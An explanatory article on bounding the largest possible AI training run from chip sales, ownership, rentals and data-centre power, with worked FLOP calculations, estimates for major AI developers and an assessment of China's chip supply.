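# Bounding the Largest Possible AI Training Run from Chip Counts and Power Capacity

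## What is a capacity bound?

A capacity bound is the size of the largest AI training run that an actor's hardware would allow, whether or not the run ever happens. The actor may be a company or a whole country. Analysts calculate the bound from things they can observe from outside, mostly the number of chips the actor holds and the electricity its buildings can draw. A training run is a very large amount of arithmetic, and each chip can do only so much arithmetic per second, so the number of chips and the length of the run limit its size. Most of the difficulty lies in the inputs, but some arises because people often use the word "bound" for numbers that aren't bounds.

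### Training, inference and the chips that do both

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. It does far more multiplications and additions at the same time than the main processor in a laptop. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware.

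A neural network can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of finding good values for them. To train a language model, chips take a stretch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and calculate the model's guess at each next token (the forward pass). They then work back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), adjust the parameters slightly, and move on to the next stretch of text, repeating this for trillions of tokens.

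*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass about twice that. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12 operations, or about 7.5e22 (7.5 × 10²²). Outsiders usually know neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so they work from the hardware instead.

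Inference is running a finished model, to answer users or to generate data. It needs only forward passes, and a company can spread it over many smaller sites, as Erben and colleagues point out. The largest training runs have instead gone to ever larger clusters, which are sets of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Both uses run on the same chips, so a fleet that trains a model this month may serve it to customers the next, and someone who counts the fleet from outside can't tell the two uses apart.

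A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the final run is the one that yields the model a developer releases. The boundaries of a run are somewhat unclear. In an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts the forward passes that generated private synthetic data for a model as part of its training, including those whose output the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Exploratory research that only teaches the engineers something does not count. These distinctions matter less for a capacity bound, because the bound assumes that the actor could use all its suitable hardware for one run.

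### FLOP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in miles and speed in miles per hour.

Counting a training run's operations, rather than its cost or duration, gives a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. The same run takes less time and money on newer chips but uses the same number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the count before training starts, that outsiders can check it at least roughly, and that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. They also warn that the link between training computation and capability has weakened, as developers put more computing into later stages of development and into inference.

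A FLOP figure depends on how multiply-add operations are counted and on the precision of the numbers. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, to match the way chipmakers quote speeds; an analyst who counts it as one gets half the figure. Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so one chip has several peak speeds. An Nvidia H100 reaches 0.989e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 1.979e15 on 8-bit numbers. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision.

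Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak 8-bit speed. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit speed, then divide by the H100's, which is 1.979e15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

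Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958e15 for the H100, twice the figure above, because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation. We use the lower figure because, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most leading training runs don't use sparsity. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, but a press report of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, not 100,000. H100e doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e may not train models equally well.

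### The formula

The European Commission and Erben and colleagues use the same formula, and so does nearly everyone else:

size of run (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × duration (seconds)

Utilisation is the average share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. If the number of chips changes during a run, the total is the sum of the formula's results for each period.

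Take 10,000 H100s that run for 100 days at 30% utilisation, the value that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommended for language models. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

10,000 × 1.979e15 × 0.30 × 8.64e6 ≈ 5.1e25 FLOP.

The 30% here is a share of the 8-bit peak. If the developer trains in 16-bit numbers and gets 30% of that lower peak, the run is half as large, about 2.6e25. Matching 30% of the 8-bit peak would take 60% of the 16-bit peak, an excellent result for a 16-bit run. A utilisation figure therefore means little without its number format. For runs that mix formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total.

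### Bound, capacity estimate and run estimate

The figure of 5.1e25 FLOP is a central estimate of capacity, not the largest run that those 10,000 chips allow. It multiplies typical values of each input, so it is a fair guess at the size of an ordinary large run on this hardware. If the developer reached 50% utilisation and kept the job going for 120 days, the run would come to 1.03e26 FLOP, about twice the estimate, on the same chips. Neither would be remarkable, since Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs and Erben and colleagues say that recent ones usually lasted two to four months.

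An official who had recorded 5.1e25 FLOP as the maximum might now accuse the developer of hiding chips that don't exist. Or she might have decided months earlier that the developer couldn't do a run above 1e26 FLOP, a threshold lawmakers have used, and that she didn't need to watch for one.

A strict upper bound sets every input at its highest defensible value. Erben and colleagues report utilisation of up to 60% for language models and think training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. At those values, the 10,000 chips allow 3.7e26 FLOP. At 100% utilisation they allow 6.2e26 FLOP, which no run on these chips can exceed within a year unless it uses a number format coarser than 8-bit. A bound that assumes less than 100% utilisation is only as certain as the evidence that real runs stay below the assumed level.

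| 10,000 H100s, 8-bit peak speed | Utilisation | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 30% | 100 | 5.1e25 |
| Good run on the same chips | 50% | 120 | 1.03e26 |
| Upper bound with defensible limits | 60% | 365 | 3.7e26 |
| Arithmetic ceiling for one year | 100% | 365 | 6.2e26 |

The number of chips also needs a defensible upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the 10,000 chips came from an estimate like that, the true number might well be 14,000, and the bound with defensible limits rises to 5.2e26, ten times the central estimate. Even 14,000 isn't a safe maximum, because one in five of these figures is off by more than a factor of 1.4, in one direction or the other.

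For the computing power of the big AI developers, Epoch AI gives a median and an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The top of that interval is useful, but it is easily mistaken for a bound. The true value should lie above it about one time in twenty, which is not what most people mean by a bound. A strict bound is safer but looser, because it assumes all the inputs are at their highest together, which hardly ever happens. The median is better for guessing what a company is probably doing, but ruling something out requires a strict bound.

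Erben and colleagues describe how a cloud company could work out a customer's "compute budget" from the peak speed of the rented chips, the time available and an "assumed average utilisation". They call the result an upper bound on the customer's training run. The run may be smaller than this, because the customer may use part of the budget for other work. But it could also exceed the bound if the customer achieves higher utilisation than the assumed average and uses all the rented chip time for one run.

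An estimate of a run that took place differs from a capacity bound because it uses the chip-hours the developer actually spent. One of the European Commission's examples is a small language model whose documentation gives 370,000 hours on H100s. At 50% of the H100's peak 16-bit performance, that is 6.5e23 FLOP. A developer with 10,000 H100s could supply that many chip-hours in 37 hours, so we can infer very little from the run about how much hardware the developer has. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs a month the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. We can't infer from this capacity what Microsoft or anyone else has run there.

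Estimates of a training run's compute also have wide errors. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models and a factor of 31 for speculative cases, in which it includes GPT-4. So when the estimate for a run exceeds its developer's capacity bound, the estimate may be wrong.

### Who asks, and why from outside

Regulators want to know how large a training run a developer could carry out because some of their rules apply only to runs above a certain size. Erben and colleagues argue that a developer could evade these rules by understating a run's size or not declaring the run at all. Export-control officials want to know what a rival country could train with the chips it has or might buy. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, describes a US strategy of denying powerful AI computing to rivals. Those rivals have reason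 to want the same information about the United States. Researchers want to measure computing power because it is one of the main inputs to AI progress.

Hardly any of them can look inside. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, so even the owners' accounts wouldn't show who uses which chips. A regulator can demand figures from a developer, but without access to the hardware it can only compare them with each other. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but a determined customer can split its work among several companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where a European regulator can't easily reach them.

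### Counting chips and measuring power

An analyst can estimate the number of chips from chipmakers' revenue, shipments and trade records, or by dividing the power a site can deliver by the power each chip needs.

The power route requires two more terms. IT power is the electrical power available to servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, so a PUE of 1.4 means 40 watts of cooling and losses for every 100 watts of IT power. PUE usually refers to an average over a period such as a year, but sizing a site requires the peak ratio, which is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

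Each H100 draws 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the servers for 10,000 H100s draw 12.75 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI adds 14% for network switches and other equipment outside the servers, which gives 14.5 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 brings the whole facility to about 20 MW. By the same calculation, a 20 MW data centre can power about 10,000 H100s. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, puts the number at about 16,000, which fits if all 20 MW reach the servers and nothing goes to switches or cooling. The 1.6-fold difference seems to come entirely from whether "20 MW" means the power of the whole facility or of the servers alone.

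Converting power into computation also requires knowing the kind of chip, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's forecast *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The power range spans a factor of five and the FLOP range a factor of thirty, so the other inputs must account for the remaining factor of six.

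Chip counts and power estimates can check each other because they rest on different evidence. Epoch AI has a model that infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Where Epoch AI could compare the results with another reference, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Its first analysis of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another. Data centres can also provide a check on chip counts. Amazon's own Trainium chips are hard to count from sales data, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats the large data centres full of them as a "robust floor" under the total.

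Neither method counts chips that are missing from sales records and housed in a building that nobody has identified in overhead images. Epoch AI says that it prioritises the largest sites and may miss many data centres below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The 20 MW building with the 10,000 H100s would be one of these smaller sites.

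## How many chips can a company use?

Chip sales are the most complete starting point for a count because they include chips in buildings that nobody has found on satellite images. To get from total sales to the number of chips one company can use, an analyst has to work out who bought the chips, how many are already running, and which of the owner's departments or tenants can use them. For Google and Meta, the last of these adds more uncertainty than the other two combined.

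### Chips sold

Chipmakers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, but they publish revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for "compute", which covers chips and servers but not networking equipment. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors about the sales mix, and divides each model's share by its average price.

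Epoch AI uses price ranges because the prices come from press reports and analysts. It assumes $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper-generation chip (the H100 or the closely related H200) in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, a chip from the next generation, Blackwell. The ranges also have to allow for Nvidia selling some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip.

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave sales figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. By his count, the company had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion through October, not counting China, and 3 million Blackwells. (He said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Hopper estimate is close, but its Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, and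 it can't fully explain why. Huang's figures also imply a price of $25,000 per Hopper, while Epoch AI attributes $126 billion of revenue to Hoppers. Dividing that revenue by that price would give 5 million chips, a quarter more than Huang's count.

Google's TPUs are harder to count, because Google buys them for itself from Broadcom, the chip company that handles their physical design and manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, about 65% of it from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of that custom processor revenue, or $12 billion, to Google. To convert this into a number of chips, it estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, plus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make, and at a margin of about 60% Google pays around $12,000. Epoch AI also has to guess the mix of TPU generations,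 which strongly affects its estimate of total computing power. In January 2026 experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google had moved to newer generations faster than its estimate assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the revision added only 5% to the estimated number of TPUs but 36% to their computing power.

Epoch AI's largest correction was to its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million, based on two large campuses with about a million chips between them and on assumptions about what share of all Trainium2s those campuses held. In February Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, though the number of chips in the two campuses was a sound minimum.

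Epoch AI notes that most of the intervals in the sales database run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The central estimates add up to about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which Nvidia sold more than 13 million.

### Chips owned

Most of these chips went to the "hyperscalers", the companies that build data centres on the largest scale: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from such customers, usually around half. It doesn't disclose each company's share, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates takes those figures from financial analysts. For instance, they estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, which is about 21% of data-centre revenue.

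Epoch AI then compared the shares with what the buyers spent on buildings and equipment. Analysts had attributed 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed constant, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in 2025. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because Meta was investing heavily in AI that year, so it raised the share to about 13%. For xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, Epoch AI counted the chips in the company's data centres instead of using revenue shares.

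The five hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, including nearly 4 million in TPUs. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave hold much of the rest, along with government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own machines.

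The errors in these figures are correlated. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has also overestimated every Nvidia customer's stock. Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore warns that two companies' intervals may overlap even when it is fairly clear which company has the larger stock.

### Chips running

Nvidia and Broadcom book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Someone still has to build the server, ship it, install it and connect it to power. If this takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the total was about 12 million. Both figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and they imply that between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power sold by the end of 2025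 wasn't yet running.

There is little evidence on how long companies take to put chips into use after receiving them. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was talking of weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell. This is a vendor's claim about its biggest and best-prepared customers, so the average buyer is probably slower.

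Assuming that every chip has the typical lag can also underestimate how many are running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work at once. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, so about 6.7 million were more than a year old at the end of the year. All of those would be running, plus a third of the newer 13.3 million, for a total of about 11 million. A one-year delay for every chip would give only 6.7 million.

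The safe choice for a capacity bound is to assume no lag, because chips that were in a warehouse on the day of the count may be working a few weeks later, and a training run lasts for months. The 16 million and 12 million are estimates of what was running on one date, so a bound for the following year should start from the 20 million.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly matter. Even if one in five of the 6.7 million H100e sold before 2025 had gone out of service, the total of 20 million would be only 7% too high.

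An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, with data to the end of 2024, included retirement and assumed that Nvidia chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of one and a half years. Two sets of failure data give figures on either side of five years. One study followed 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs for six years and found one failure per chip every 2.9 years. Meta had 268 GPU failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip every nine years. Many of these faults didn't destroy the chip, so both figures probably understate how long chips last. Epoch AI's total for all Nvidia chips was 3e21 FLOP/s with an average life of three years and 4e21 FLOP/s with nine, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about prices or lags. For an upper bound, the analyst can ignore retirement, because doing so can only make the count too high.

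### Chips used

OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Ownership figures list rented chips under the cloud company, so a bound for OpenAI based on them would be near zero. The same figures would overstate the chips available to Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI divisions of Google and Meta, because these divisions get only part of what their parent companies own.

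Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025. They cover all the chips each developer had available for research, training and inference, including idle ones.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
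| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it mostly uses two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose chip counts its parent company has largely made public. The two sites held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and other sites and rented chips added perhaps 60,000. The main uncertainty is whether some of a further 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were running by then. Epoch AI also publishes a breakdown that gives more weight to this possibility, with a median of 635,000 H100e and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

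### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It said the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI takes these figures to mean IT power but gives a 10% chance that they cover whole facilities, including cooling. If so, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

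Epoch AI then has to guess which chips used the power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the power OpenAI added each year went to the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year, allowing for a short lag. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and a million older A100s, which need 1,000. Then 100 megawatts (MW) of new capacity would count as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

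By this method, OpenAI has about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells at the end of 2025. Including its share of the server and network equipment, a Hopper draws 1,453 watts and a GB200 draws 2,090, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. The 248 chips draw 424 kilowatts and equal 401 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's central value for OpenAI's IT power is 1,950 MW, slightly above the disclosed figure, and 1,950 × 945 is 1.84 million H100e. The full calculation, which also includes the remaining A100s and samples each uncertain input from a range, has a median of 1.74 million.

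OpenAI's power capacity grew about ninefold in two years, but its computing power grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100e to 1.74 million, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The lag therefore matters for OpenAI, because if new chips took longer to reach its data centres, its 2025 additions included fewer Blackwells and the same 1.9 GW supplied less computing power.

An analyst can also estimate how many chips a company can use from its spending. The press reported that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An analyst can use these totals to estimate OpenAI's annual rate of spending at the end of each year, then divide by the cost of renting one H100e for a year. Epoch AI used the same method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. It estimated that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of $3.58 billion and that the price was $1.95 per H100e-hour.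 With 8,760 hours in a year, the result is about 209,000 H100e.

The spending method estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 6% of the power method's estimate. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The intervals overlap in both years, so the estimates don't contradict each other. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, while the spending method depends on rental prices and on how spending grew within each year.

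Both methods probably leave out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. But OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to research, which is a good reason to exclude them from a bound on the size of its training runs.

Anthropic hasn't published a power figure. Epoch AI uses 1.4 GW, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and widens the interval because a competitor may not be a neutral source. About half of that power probably fed Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest. Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, according to the memo, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. The evidence for a minimum is firmer, since Amazon built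 a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

### Why Google and Meta are harder

Nobody outside Google knows how many of Google's chips DeepMind can use. Epoch AI starts from the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and assumes that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, are running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half, where businesses pay to use its models, and 57% of the other half. That makes 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

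The two percentages are mostly guesswork. The first could be anywhere from 20% to 61%, and the second from 40% to 81%. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that about 40% of Google's total computing goes to training at DeepMind. If so, that training would take up most of the half that doesn't serve the cloud, leaving little for search, advertising and maps. Epoch AI notes this tension but doesn't resolve it.

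Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million H100e of Meta's chips were running at the end of 2025 and that Meta's AI division had about half of them (between a third and four-fifths). Epoch calls this estimate "pretty rough". It is based partly on a mid-2025 podcast in which industry analysts said that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems. Rented chips add about 90,000 H100e, though this number could be zero because Meta had only just signed its large cloud contracts.

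These shares are less useful for bounding a training run than for estimating what the divisions were doing. Meta could move chips from advertising to one very large training run for a few months, though it would lose revenue. A cautious bound for Meta therefore starts from the whole company's 2.31 million H100e, more than twice the median for its AI division. Google could also move chips between departments, but it can't take back those it has contracted to outside customers, including Anthropic, without breaking the contracts.

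### The renting of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, which is nearly a quarter of Anthropic's total computing capacity five months earlier. The deal didn't change who owned the chips or where they were. Satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling equipment, and Nvidia's sales records would still lead to SpaceX.

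By mid-2026 SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. After Colossus 1 went to Anthropic, SpaceX's own AI developers had about 1.1 million, or fewer if Anthropic was already using much of Colossus 2. SpaceX has also agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100e, from October 2026, and has a smaller contract with the AI start-up Reflection. Treating all the chips SpaceX bought as available to SpaceXAI would therefore overstate what SpaceXAI could train and understate what Anthropic could.

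Counting only the chips a company owns can overstate or understate how many it can use. Google owns more AI chips than any other company and rents some of them to Anthropic, but it also has a deal to rent chips from SpaceX. An analyst therefore has to subtract the chips a company rents out and add the ones it rents from others. Companies disclose many of their large rental contracts, usually because they have shareholders to inform, but smaller ones may never become public. SpaceX could get Colossus 1 back when the contract ends, so a bound for SpaceXAI over several years shouldn't leave it out entirely.

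### How much of the world's computing the labs use

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI computing power running worldwide, according to Epoch AI. The share is 10% if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 15% if they start two quarters after. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%, and the five largest developers probably had less than half.

The later estimates for the five developers fit this. Their medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running with a one-quarter lag. If a longer lag left only 12 million running, the share would be about half, or somewhat less because the longer lag would also reduce the numbers for Google and Meta.

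The rest of the chips run recommender systems, image and video models, scientific work and smaller developers' language models, among other things. Many belong to cloud companies that would rent them to anyone with enough money. A developer's current stock therefore only weakly limits what it could use a year from now, particularly when it is growing fast. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the world does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Before then, they would run short of other people's chips to rent, and their growth would depend on how many new chips the industry can make.

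### Sales in autumn 2026

Chip sales have kept rising since the December 2025 count. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, and sales to other data-centre customers nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%. The forecast includes no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

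Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of revenue in the October quarter, its first quarter of production shipments. The revenue method is least reliable when a chip is new, because outsiders have had little time to collect prices and any error in the price directly causes an error in the chip count.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs to its customers in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e. That was twice the computing power delivered in the previous quarter, from 65% more chips. Across all chipmakers, the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock has grown at the same pace, it rose from 20 million H100e in December 2025 to more than 40 million by the end of October 2026.

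## How many chips does a country have?

A country's chip total can mean the chips inside its borders or the chips its companies can use. For China, the two totals may differ by about a million H100e because Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. China's chips are also harder to count than any other large country's. US export rules bar Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, so part of China's supply moves through channels that leave few accurate records.

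In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, added up China's four sources of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these figures, which run roughly to the end of 2025:

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
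| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide. ChinaTalk got what it calls a 90% range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up the low ends and the high ends of four ranges, so 4.8 million is more useful as a strict upper bound than as one end of a confidence interval.

### Legal imports

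Zakaria has the most confidence in the figure for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies and their filings show much of what they sell to China. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, and he estimates they bought about 198,000. This is the least certain of his legal import estimates, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

Nvidia then designed chips for China to fit each version of the export rules. The A800 and H800 had about the same arithmetic speed as the originals but slower links to other chips. The H20 came next, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Zakaria thinks an H20 may beat an H100 at answering users' questions, so H100e understates what these chips add to inference and is better suited to bounding training.

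His count leaves out the H200, which the US began to allow into China case by case in December 2025. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers, according to IFP, and had reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Later that month, Jensen Huang said production would restart. According to figures that a US congressional committee released in November, American officials approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million AI chips that chipmakers asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) points out that approved chips haven't necessarily been delivered. The committee lists the large approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

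An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would add about 880,000 H100e, nearly half the total inside China at the end of 2025. An estimate of what China has today should leave them out, but a bound on what it could have within a year should include them, since a decision in Washington or Beijing could release them quickly. H200s held in Hong Kong should be treated the same way. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so a chip in a warehouse there doesn't appear among mainland China's imports, but it could reach a mainland data centre within days.

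### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Zakaria, using Epoch AI's data, counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 of the faster Ascend 910C (499,000 H100e). Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon together contribute about 167,000 H100e, and five smaller companies about 37,000. The sales counts are fairly reliable, since several of these companies report their sales or plan to list their shares. The chips' speeds are less certain because outsiders have done little to test whether they match the makers' claims.

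Memory limits how fast Huawei can add to this total. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to their processors, and foreign companies make most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

If the world's stock grew by 20 million H100e in the first ten months of 2026 and Nvidia made about two-thirds of that, Nvidia's output for the year would be around 16 million. At 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would make at most about 600,000 H100e, somewhat less than the 700,000 Zakaria counts for 2024 and 2025 together. The 2028 forecast assumes that Huawei won't buy or smuggle foreign memory, so it can't serve as a bound.

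### What customs records can show

Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips end up. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, points out that Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing address and doesn't have to disclose in its filings where the chips go. Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of GPUs between February and April 2025, about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia expected for the quarter. Some of those chips went into Malaysian data centres, and some were probably shipped on to other countries.

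Customs records track where goods are shipped. They list a product code, value, country of origin and destination for every shipment that crosses a border, and many countries publish the totals. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, combines these records with data on domestic production to estimate each country's share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is consistent with Zakaria's three sources inside China, which add up to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, although the explorer covers a slightly different period.

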